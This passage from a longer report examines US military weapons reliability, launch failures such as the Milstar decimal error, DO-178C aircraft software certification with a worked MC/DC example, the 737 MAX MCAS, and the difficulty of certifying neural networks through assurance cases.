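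The Army wanted a small surveillance drone for its infantry brigades to run for 23 hours between serious failures, but in a 2009 test it ran for 1.5 hours. DOT&E calculated that each brigade would need 129 spare drones to keep up its operations.

The Board wrote that "no amount of testing will compensate" for a badly planned reliability program. It also found that developmental tests frequently exposed the faults, but that programs lacked the time or money to fix them and went into operational testing anyway. The officials who certified a system as ready usually knew the risk. So in many of these cases, schedules and budgets appear to have been as much to blame as missing tests.

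The Board thought the loss of experienced staff and short-sighted cost-cutting might explain the end of reliability growth better than the reform policy itself, and it called many of the reforms beneficial. But Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, told a National Research Council workshop that the reliability problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when the reforms eliminated standards, ended central oversight of developmental testing and cut staff severely.

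### Did reliability really fall?

DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* has the longest comparison of reliability. Nearly 64 percent of systems met their reliability thresholds in operational tests from fiscal 1985 to 1996, compared with 56 percent (75 of 135) from 1997 to 2013.

DOT&E gave no count for 1985 to 1996, but we can estimate one from its other figures. Gilmore, its director at the time, counted 170 systems from 1985 through fiscal 2011. DOT&E counted 118 from 1997 to 2012, including 13 in 2012, so 105 of the 170 belong to the later period. That leaves about 65 for the earlier period, if the two counts cover the same kinds of system.

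With samples of 65 and 135, a drop of eight points could easily be chance. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in four. The 95 percent range for the change runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 6. DOT&E would need nearly 600 systems in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real eight-point drop, and it evaluates about eight a year. Its own analysts also found that the downward trend was not statistically significant. They noticed that more of the early systems had beaten their thresholds comfortably, though the typical system did about equally well in each period.

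Other counts show a steeper fall. According to the National Research Council, which gives no sample sizes, the Pentagon estimated that 41 percent of operational tests on its largest programs met reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but only 20 percent did between 1996 and 2000. These figures conflict with DOT&E's 64 percent unless the two cover different systems. Fries (2015), who chaired the Council's panel, told a statistics conference in *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that 25 to 60 percent of systems fail, depending on the years chosen.

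Single years are almost useless. In fiscal 2004, DOT&E found 7 of 14 systems unsuitable, against 29 of the 112 it had judged before that. Four years later the share was back to a quarter or a third. (For 2008, DOT&E reported two unsuitable systems out of eight in its annual report, and two out of six in a later memo.)

The test results show that American weapons were often unreliable before the reforms, under the full set of military standards, and that cutting the standards didn't help. They don't show that the reforms made the weapons less reliable.

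### Other explanations

Weapons became more complex over the same years, with far more software and more links to other systems, which gave them more ways to fail whatever the rules. But when DOT&E sorted the 51 systems that missed their reliability thresholds between 1997 and 2012 by root cause, software accounted for only 12 percent. Weak design margins and poor engineering management together accounted for 76 percent. Growth testing is meant to catch weak margins, such as a bracket that can't withstand vibration.

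Requirements may also have become too ambitious. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles that it later canceled, had reliability targets nearly ten times what existing vehicles achieved. A system can miss a target like that and still be better than the one it replaces. Stricter evaluation by DOT&E is a weaker explanation, because the services set the reliability thresholds and DOT&E only measures systems against them.

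Money was tight in the 1990s too. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) cites research that found unit cost growth of about 30 percent in programs begun when budgets were tight, compared with 10 percent in those begun in better years. This research measured cost, not reliability, but a program short of money is likely to cut reliability work first, because nobody will notice until years later. The Defense Science Board says that during the wars after 2001, commanders' urgent needs sometimes took priority over rigorous testing. In 2005, DOT&E saw effectiveness improving while suitability got worse, and thought faster fielding of weapons might be the cause.

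Aircraft failures are the hardest to blame on the end of reliability growth, because most Navy and Air Force aircraft programs kept the practice and many of them still failed on reliability. The Board says these programs started from poor requirements and usually didn't correct the problems testers reported. That may be right, but it means the practice did little good by itself.

The reforms didn't make programs faster either. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense* (2009), Senator Carl Levin said the Pentagon's 95 largest programs were running almost two years late on average and had overspent their research budgets by 40 percent. He blamed neglected engineering, testing and prototypes, along with immature technology and unrealistic estimates. Poor reliability directly caused some of the delays. The V-22,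 an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to fix its suitability problems. Testing itself was seldom the obstacle. In DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*, problems with running tests contributed to delays in 26 of 115 delayed programs and were never the only cause.

### Putting the rule back

The Pentagon quickly reversed course after the Board reported. In July 2008 it ordered every program to include reliability growth in design and development (DiPetto 2008, *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*). Congress restored a director of developmental testing the next year but did not bring back the old military standard. DOT&E argued that the old standard had only listed tasks for contractors, and wanted a new one that required them to find and remove the ways a system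 could fail.

If dropping the rule had caused the trouble, restoring it should have helped. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, looked for an improvement. For *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, Bell, Avery and Wells asked the analysts who followed each program what the program had done. The share of programs with a reliability growth strategy rose from 55 percent before the new policy to 92 percent in 2012 and 2013. Yet in operational tests, 14 of the 24 systems with growth curves (58 percent) met their reliability requirements, against 9 of the 14 without (64 percent). Some programs had drawn the curve as an afterthought because DOT&E asked to see one. In a 2015 assessment, IDA still found that only about half of systems met their requirements.

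Meeting a reliability requirement before operational testing did separate good programs from bad. Some programs set a reliability level that the system had to reach in developmental testing before it could move on to operational testing. Of the 15 that set such a level and reached it, 13 passed operational testing. Seven systems missed theirs and went ahead anyway, and all seven failed. Bell and colleagues call this result obvious, and it is, since a system that does badly in one test will probably do badly in another a few months later. It doesn't prove that such requirements make equipment better, but if managers had enforced them, those seven systems would have gone back for more work before operational testing.

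Big programs take ten years or more, so the new policy may not have had time to work by 2015. The survey suggests another reason, that an office can restore the paperwork in a year but needs much longer to rebuild its engineering staff.

### Six rockets in nine months

The effect of the cuts is easier to trace in rocket launches, because each launch clearly succeeds or fails and investigators examine each failure in detail. Between August 1998 and May 1999, American companies lost six launches, three of them commercial. The other three were consecutive launches of the Titan IV, the Air Force's largest rocket. Those three rockets and their satellites cost about $3 billion.

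The first Titan broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff with a spy satellite aboard. Damaged wiring shorted and interrupted power to the guidance system, and the rocket pitched over. The second carried a missile-warning satellite on an upper stage built in two parts. Technicians had wrapped insulating tape over a connector, which kept it from pulling apart, and the two parts failed to separate properly. Both were workmanship errors that a careful inspector might have caught.

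The third carried a Milstar satellite, part of a communications network designed to work even during a nuclear war. After separating from the Titan, an upper stage called Centaur was to take the satellite to a high orbit. Centaur steered by measuring how fast it was turning, and its software smoothed the roll measurements with a filter that depended on a few constants. A Lockheed Martin engineer typed the constants into a file by hand and entered one as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

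Because the decimal point was one place off, the filter reduced almost any roll reading to nearly zero. Engineers had added the filter years earlier to deal with sloshing fuel, later decided it was unnecessary, and left it in to keep the software the same from flight to flight.

Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. A separate contractor was responsible for independently verifying the flight software, but it ran its simulations with standard filter values instead of the ones for this flight. In the days before launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the filtered sensor readings showed almost no rotation. The readings should have shown a small, steady rotation, because a rocket on the pad turns with the earth. The engineers raised the discrepancy with colleagues in Denver, but nobody fully investigated it.

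The rocket lifted off on April 30, 1999, and the Titan worked as planned. Once the Centaur upper stage took over, it began to roll, but its computer did not register the roll and so did not correct it. The stage then lost control in pitch and yaw as well. While it coasted between engine burns, its small thrusters fired repeatedly to steady it until they ran out of propellant. The later burns pushed the unsteady stage in the wrong directions, leaving the Milstar satellite thousands of miles too low to be useful. The satellite alone had cost about $800 million.

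One simulation with the real constants would very probably have exposed the error, so this is an unusually clear case of a missing check causing a loss. The link to the reforms is a little less clear. The Air Force was moving from "oversight", checking the contractor's work itself, to "insight", monitoring the contractor's processes. Since 1994 the Titan office had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. But a Titan IV had also blown up in 1993, before most of the cuts, and the government's engineers might have missed a mistyped number too.

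### Mission assurance and its price

The Air Force asked a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired general and former chief of staff, to review its launches. In November 1999, the panel blamed weak engineering discipline and unclear responsibility, and said the government had made both worse by withdrawing its own experts too early. The Air Force then rebuilt what it calls mission assurance. For each launch, its engineers and those of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that serves the government, check the hardware, software and test records independently of the company, and a named official is responsible for the decision to fly.

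The Titan IV flew 12 more times without a failure. It had failed 4 times in its first 27 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 15 percent chance of 12 straight successes, so this run alone is only mild evidence of improvement. The longer record of United Launch Alliance, the Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture that took over most military launches, is much stronger evidence. The company flew its hundredth mission in October 2015 without having lost a payload. Its worst result was a 2007 flight that left its satellites in a lower orbit than planned. A company whose rockets failed one time in twenty would have less than a 1 percent chance of flying 100 missions without a failure.

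Mission assurance doesn't fully explain the Alliance's success. Its Atlas V and Delta IV rockets were newer designs than the Titan and simpler to prepare, and a company with steady government orders can afford to be careful. The launches were also expensive. By 2012 the cost per launch had risen so much that the law required the Pentagon to justify the program to Congress again. Because the Alliance had no competitors, nobody could tell how much of the price went to safety.

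### SpaceX and certification

SpaceX took the opposite approach, testing whole rockets, fixing what failed and testing again. Its first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008, and the first of those flights destroyed a small satellite built by Air Force Academy cadets. The fourth flight reached orbit. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for the first two attempts, knowing that they might fail.

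SpaceX's larger Falcon 9 needed Air Force certification to carry the military's most valuable satellites. In 2013 the two sides signed an agreement that covered 125 criteria, more than 2,800 tasks, 700 audits and three successful flights. The Air Force put 150 people and more than $60 million into the work. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2014 but took until May 26, 2015. Meanwhile, it had ordered 36 rocket cores from United Launch Alliance without competition, and SpaceX had sued over the order.

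Welch also reviewed this process and found it heavy-handed, although his own panel had called for closer supervision in 1999. He thought the Air Force had treated certification as approval of every design detail, asking SpaceX to change its rocket and even its organization, when it needed only enough evidence to trust the result.

A month after certification, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo for NASA broke apart in flight. SpaceX traced the loss to a steel strut that snapped at about a fifth of the load its supplier had rated it for. NASA's reviewers faulted the company for using an industrial-grade part without testing it adequately. The audits had not found the bad strut. Another Falcon 9 exploded on its pad in September 2016, during fueling for an engine test.

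Neither rocket carried a military satellite. SpaceX flew often for other customers, so it found these faults on their launches, and each time it fixed the fault and flew again within about six months. The Falcon 9 had flown more than thirty times before it launched its first satellite for the National Reconnaissance Office in May 2017. Few weapons are tested this way, because few have commercial customers willing to bear the early losses.

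Opening the market to a second company also lowered the price without removing the checks. In 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million, about 40 percent less than the Air Force had expected to pay, and that price still included mission assurance.

The military now adjusts its checks to the payload. Under its current launch program, satellites whose loss it can tolerate go on a commercial-style track that has lighter supervision and is open to new companies. The most valuable satellites get full mission assurance and fly on certified rockets. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 launches on this more demanding track among three companies, and SpaceX received 28.

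## How aircraft software is certified under DO-178C

Civil aviation grades software by the harm a failure could do, much as the Space Force checks a launch more closely when the satellite is more valuable. RTCA, an American standards body, published the first guidelines in 1982. A committee of manufacturers, airlines, academics and regulators developed them, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). A 1992 revision became the worldwide standard, and the current version, DO-178C, replaced it in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts software developed this way. A company may propose another method, but it has to convince the agency, and few try.

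Airliner software has an excellent safety record, so DO-178C is the best-known candidate for a safety rule that works. It is also expensive to follow, and it was designed for programs that people write line by line.

### From hazard to level

Before anyone writes code, engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or acted when it shouldn't. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wing that open after landing. They sharply reduce the wing's lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes grip. If they opened a few hundred feet above the runway, the aircraft could crash. The engineers therefore rate that failure as catastrophic, and the software that controls the spoilers has to meet Level A, the strictest of DO-178C's five levels.

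| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
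| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is something the company has to show, such as that the code matches the design or that every requirement has a test. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) points out that the standard itself warns against treating its tables of objectives as checklists. The biggest drop in work is between Levels C and D, because Level D has 36 fewer objectives. Level C has only nine fewer than Level A, though at Level A people other than its author must check far more of the work.

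Regulators want catastrophic hardware failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula used earlier for the cargo drone, testing software to that standard with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Since nobody can do that, regulators control how carefully people write and check the software, and treat that care as a sign that it will work.

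### From requirement to code

Suppose the software must open the spoilers when the thrust levers are at idle and either both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the main wheels are spinning fast. Engineers break this into smaller requirements that a programmer can implement directly, such as one defining the wheel speed that counts as "fast". They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it.

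Reviewers must be able to trace these records in both directions, from a requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, and from a line of code to see why it is there. The Centaur stage that lost the Milstar satellite carried a roll filter that its engineers had decided they didn't need. A reviewer working backward from the code would probably have asked them to justify the filter or remove it.

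The FAA relies heavily on designated engineering representatives, engineers it authorizes to approve technical data on its behalf. Most of them work for the companies whose software they approve. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that more than 93 percent of the representatives who answered its survey were company employees.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes. This measurement is called structural coverage analysis. If some code never ran, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody specified.

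### Four tests in place of eight

The Level A measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a decision, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the decision's outcome.

The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the levers are at idle, B means both legs carry weight, and C means the wheels are spinning fast. These three conditions have eight possible true-or-false combinations, but four tests are enough.

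| Test | A: levers at idle | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels spinning fast | Correct result | When this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Open | Landed, wheels sliding on water |
| 2 | False | True | False | Closed | Starting to take off |
| 3 | True | False | False | Closed | Gliding toward the runway |
| 4 | True | False | True | Open | Wheels just touching down |

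Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The lower levels require less test coverage. At Level B, two tests would be enough here, one that opens the spoilers and one that doesn't. At Level C, one test that opens them could be enough. If the programmer had forgotten condition C, tests 1 and 2 would satisfy Level B coverage and pass despite the mistake, but test 4 would fail.

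MC/DC can still miss errors, because tests can reach all the code without showing that it is correct. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, the rule in most programming languages becomes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the correct result, and the coverage is still complete, but the spoilers will open whenever the wheels are spinning fast, including on every takeoff. The four tests would have caught the error if the engineer had chosen a different second test, with the levers forward, no weight on the legs and the wheels spinning. Any test written from a requirement about takeoff would also have caught it, which is why tests written from requirements come first.

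The requirement can also be wrong. The spoiler rule is a simplified version of the one on the Airbus A320. In September 1993, an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a gusty crosswind. The right wheels touched down first, and the left leg did not take weight until about nine seconds later. Meanwhile, the wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up. The computer therefore received the same inputs as in test 3, where the aircraft was still in the air, and it kept the spoilers closed, as its designers had specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

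### What the standard costs

No independent study reliably measures how much of a program's cost comes from DO-178C. The percentages people cite come mostly from companies that sell certification tools or advice.

The best evidence on users' experience dates from the late 1990s, when companies complained that certification took too much time and money and the FAA commissioned an independent team to investigate. Hayhurst and colleagues sent over 200 questions to 416 people at more than 70 companies and got 292 usable replies. About 30 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with the approval process, and those who had done more certifications were no more satisfied. The sample wasn't random, because companies had volunteered their staff.

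Respondents were more critical of MC/DC. According to the National Research Council, 75 percent called its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive, 59 percent said it rarely revealed errors, and another 12 percent said it never did.

In a 2000 experiment, however, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson of MIT added MC/DC tests to the functional tests for a small scientific satellite's attitude-control software. The added tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed, and took about 40 percent of the total testing time. The experiment covered only one small program, but it measured results, while the survey collected opinions. Even a test that rarely finds an error may be worth running on software that could bring down an aircraft.

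Respondents complained more about unclear rules than strict ones. On each of the basic steps, such as writing requirements and verifying code, at least 85 percent called the FAA's written guidance barely sufficient or insufficient. Seventy-six percent said approving authorities were inconsistent. Most respondents were content with the number of audits (62 percent) and their length (79 percent). Hayhurst and colleagues thought poor guidance was causing major delays and needless expense. The survey supports the view of Kapusta and colleagues that the Pentagon's unclear requirements slow the adoption of AI.

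Good software also takes a long time to write for reasons unrelated to paperwork. The Air Force's F-22 fighter had been in development since 1986, and the National Research Council reported that observers blamed much of the slow pace on the difficulty of making its complex software dependable. Unstable software contributed to the loss of at least one test aircraft, and waiving a certificate would not have made the software more stable.

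### Does the standard make software safer?

By 2007, investigators had implicated avionics software in only a handful of incidents, and many engineers credited DO-178B, the version then in force. A National Research Council committee agreed that such incidents were rare but did not accept that DO-178B was the reason. It found "no established universal correlation between process and dependability" in software generally.

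The effect of certification is hard to measure, partly because no comparable fleet of airliners flies with uncertified software. The nearest thing to a controlled test compares software certified at different levels. In a study published in 2001, Andy German and Gavin Mooney analyzed software that had already been certified at Levels A and B. They found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of which were serious defects that affected safety. Since the main difference between the two levels is MC/DC, which only Level A requires, the extra coverage seems to have done little to reduce anomalies in those systems.

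This evidence weakens the case for the last and most expensive step of the standard. It is less informative about the other steps, because both groups had passed more than 60 objectives. One study also can't settle the disagreement with the satellite experiment, which measured the errors that tests caught, not those that remained.

The committee attributed the good record partly to culture. Avionics developers know that many lives depend on their work, so they act cautiously, distrust their intuition and welcome criticism. The standard may support that culture even if some of its procedures do little by themselves. If so, an organization that copied the paperwork without the culture would benefit less than it hoped, as programs did when they drew reliability growth curves as an afterthought.

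Formal certification can do little to make software secure. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, which cost many millions of dollars and took until about three years after release. For Windows Server 2003, it instead analyzed likely attacks and scanned the code for errors during development. Before it had any certificate, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000. The National Research Council explains that evaluators had examined documents and security features, while attackers exploited coding errors anywhere in the system. DO-178C at least requires people to examine and run the code used on the aircraft.

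Medical devices are a rougher comparison because they had no uniform software standard. Faulty software caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls in an FDA study covering 1992 to 1998, and in 192 of those 242, developers had introduced the fault while changing the software later. DO-178C makes engineers assess the effect of each change and re-verify the software it affects, which slows updates but checks for this kind of fault.

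Software developed with this care can still contain errors that no coverage measure would reveal. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its main electrical power because a counter in the generator controls would overflow. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about 248 days. A test could run every line of the code in seconds and still miss the error unless someone thought to check what happens after that long.

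### The 737 MAX

The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding bugs accounted for only 3 percent of the failures due to developers' mistakes. By far the largest class of problems comes from misunderstanding what the software should do.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act again if the pilots interrupted it. On each flight, MCAS measured the wing's angle to the airflow with a single sensor.

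Boeing's engineers had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would recognize it and counter it within seconds. The engineers checked this in a simulator by moving the tail. But the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that they didn't reproduce the false warnings a broken sensor would set off at the same time.

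On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than twenty times as the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another sensor failure led to a similar crash in Ethiopia that killed 157. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

The MCAS code did what its requirements specified, but a requirement was wrong, so in the terms of the first section the software passed verification but failed validation. Level A testing would have been more thorough, but it would have checked the code against the same wrong requirement and passed it. The mistake was in the safety assessment, which DO-178C takes as its starting point. A more severe rating there would have required Boeing to add a second sensor, because aviation rules don't allow a single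 failure to cause a catastrophe.

Weak oversight probably played a part. Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved much of the work, and an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that FAA staff didn't fully understand MCAS. Closer supervision might not have been enough, though, because the assumption about pilots' reactions was consistent with the FAA's own guidance.

Verification also failed, in a smaller way. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that came on when its two sensors disagreed. A supplier's software tied the alert to an optional display, so it didn't work on most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers found this in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and put off the fix.

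### How the US military uses it

The Air Force's KC-46 tanker also has an MCAS. It compares two sensors, and the pilots' controls override it. The tanker is a modified Boeing 767 with FAA certificates as well as military approval, so DO-178C applied to its software much as it did to the 737 MAX's, but the tanker's requirements for MCAS were better.

Few military programs follow the civil process this closely. American military aircraft don't need FAA approval, because each service certifies its own. The services share a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, which cites civil standards but doesn't require them. Programs rely on DO-178C most when the aircraft began as an airliner, or when its radios and navigation equipment have to work in civil airspace. Britain couldn't certify some of its Chinook helicopters because it couldn't get all the evidence it wanted.

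The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets how much work software needs by a different method, which combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. Software that can cause a death by its own action goes into the strictest of five categories, and engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code. Software that only gives information to a person who then decides goes into the third category, even if a mistake could kill, and engineers don't have to analyze its design or code for safety.

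Lighter requirements for software that a person supervises make sense if the person can catch its mistakes. Boeing made that assumption about 737 MAX pilots. A targeting aid that only recommends targets would get the lighter treatment, although automation bias makes its operator a less reliable safeguard than that treatment requires. DO-178C wouldn't help, because it covers whether an aircraft can fly safely, not whether a weapon chooses the right target.

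### Why neural networks don't fit

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Training software adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The cargo drone's vision model might be required to choose flat, open ground. But no engineer could derive the four-millionth weight from that requirement or explain what that weight is for, so the code can't be traced back to the requirement.

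Structural coverage also loses its meaning, because the program that runs the network has almost no decisions like "A and (B or C)". It does the same arithmetic on every photograph, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. That test doesn't show whether the network will handle the next photograph correctly.

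The network gives the same answer each time it is shown the same photograph, but that answer depends on patterns in its training data. No reviewer could find the drone's trouble with snow-covered roofs by reading the code. Engineers therefore have to examine the data as closely as they used to examine the program, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) agrees. They also have to show that the network works on scenes that were not in its training data. The spoiler example had no real equivalent to this problem, because it had only eight possible combinations.

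### Where the rules for learned software stand

Level D software is the easiest place to start certifying machine learning, since it must meet only 26 objectives and needs no structural coverage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argued that a learned system could meet them all. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has since agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small neural network that suggests a fuel-saving cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the network had to meet the normal safety standard.

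The FAA has deliberately learned from particular products before writing general rules. Its European counterpart, EASA, started with the rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it published a third draft of its technical guidance. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation, as Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA will not at first accept learned components at Levels A or B.

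Both agencies are also waiting for a joint standard from two standards bodies, SAE International in America and EUROCAE in Europe, whose committee began work in 2019. The draft, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, adds steps for machine-learned software alongside DO-178C, such as checking that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. It covers software only up to Level C, and only models that learned from labeled examples and stopped learning before they went into service. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for supporting documents.

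The FAA thinks the committee's draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evidence about the finished model. The National Research Council made a similar complaint about DO-178B. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, and to show that the deployed system meets them. These requirements would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

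The draft standard covers small, fixed networks that do one job, and nobody has proposed using it to certify a chatbot to fly an aircraft. The seven-year wait for the standard therefore matters less than it might seem for the Pentagon's policy, which aims to put new models in service within 30 days of release.

### The assurance case

Some engineers would replace much of the list of objectives with an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council recommended something similar in 2007, which it called a "dependability case". Developers would state what the system must do and what they assume about its surroundings, then give the evidence. They could choose their own methods but would have to justify departures from good practice. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost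 no more than a tenth as much as building it (National Research Council).

For the cargo drone, the top claim might be that it lands without endangering the platoon. Three smaller claims would support it: the vision model recognizes unsafe ground in the conditions where the army will fly, the drone climbs away if the model's confidence is low, and the operator can stop a landing in time. Test flights support the first of these, and a reviewer can ask whether they included snow. Fault tests support the second, and trials with tired soldiers support the third.

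In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues tried the method on a much harder problem, a hypothetical Level A system that uses neural networks and cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's center line after touchdown. They argued that the designers had specified the right behavior (the part on which MCAS failed), that the system behaved as specified, and that nothing else in it could cause unacceptable harm. The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy.

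A single neural network can't detect its own errors on a runway it wasn't trained on. Paul and colleagues therefore used three networks, each with its own camera, and had the flight computer announce a failure if all three disagreed for ten cycles in a row. This doesn't help if the networks share a weakness and all give the same wrong answer. They present the arrangement as a simple example and list basic problems that remain unsolved, including how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for a sensor, and how to test efficiently whether the training data are representative.

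Kapusta and colleagues propose assurance cases for military AI in general. They expect these to save time, partly because developers could reuse existing test results. A single argument would also expose problems that separate departments miss. In their example, security testers probe a robot's software and a safety board checks its machinery, but neither considers that a printed pattern in front of the robot's camera could make it swerve.

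The main danger with a safety case is that people will write it to support a conclusion they have already chosen. Britain required one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, and BAE Systems completed it in 2004. Officials accepted it even though it left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Khlaaf and Myers West see a newer version of the problem in AI companies, which they accuse of using the term "safety case" while changing its meaning.

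Where reviewers are independent and competent, an assurance case could suit software that changes often. If the army gave the drone a new vision model, it would need new evidence that the model recognizes unsafe ground, but the evidence about the operator's stop button would still hold. The army could also use run-time assurance, in which a small conventional program monitors the learned model and takes over when the model breaks a simple rule, such as landing on a slope of more than ten degrees. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (FAA, 2026) assessed this approach among others. Engineers could certify the small program once, to a high level, and replace the learned model every few months. This works only for dangers that someone can put into a simple rule. The slope rule, for example, would allow the drone to land on a flat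 roof covered in snow.

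## The British Chinook helicopters that could not be certified

In the 1990s Britain's Ministry of Defence expected to rely on an assurance case for the cockpit software of eight new Chinook transport helicopters. The ministry assumed it could argue that the software was safe because it resembled software the Dutch air force was already flying. That argument failed, and although Boeing delivered the helicopters in 2001, the Royal Air Force (RAF) did not have all eight ready for operations until 2010. By then British troops had been fighting in southern Afghanistan for four years, and their commanders wanted more helicopters.

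### The order and the cockpit

The ministry ordered 14 Chinooks in 1995. Six were the Mk2a, the standard model at the time, and they flew satisfactorily from delivery. The other eight were to be the Mk3, an enhanced version for special forces with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report to Parliament by the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, gives their planned cost as £259 million, or about £32 million each. The Mk3s were due in service in November 1998.

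Engineers later found that the displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit in the existing cockpit. The fully digital cockpit that the Dutch had bought would have solved the problem, but the program couldn't afford it. The ministry chose a hybrid, used in no other Chinook, that combined some of the old analogue instruments with new digital displays.

According to Army Technology, *The Times* later claimed that officials had tried to save money by installing their own avionics software instead of Boeing's, and the ministry denied it. The auditors' account doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that cost determined the choice of cockpit.

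The ministry had also listed 100 "essential" features for the Mk3, and the contract covered 55 of them. Of those, 23, such as room for troops, came with any Chinook. For most of the other 45, the ministry could find no record of why it hadn't ordered them. Sir Peter Spencer, who inherited the project as head of the procurement agency, recalled that one requirement was protection against any missile from any direction. So the Mk3 would have disappointed special forces even if its software had been certified.

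### The missing evidence

By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight helicopters, which met the contract's requirements and exceeded some of them. But the contract did not require anyone to analyze the software's code and documents against British defense standards. Without that analysis, the ministry could not show that the flight instruments would give pilots correct information.

Officials had left it out because they expected to rely on the helicopters' similarity to the Dutch ones. Similarity can be good evidence, but only for the parts that are the same. A display that works in a fully digital cockpit may behave differently when it has to exchange data with older equipment, and nobody else had flown this combination.

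The ministry struggled to get the evidence afterwards. To examine the software properly, assessors needed its source code, the text that programmers write, but the suppliers owned it. Army Technology reports that Boeing refused to hand it over. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors was willing to share some data, but the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the older software didn't suit British assessors' methods.

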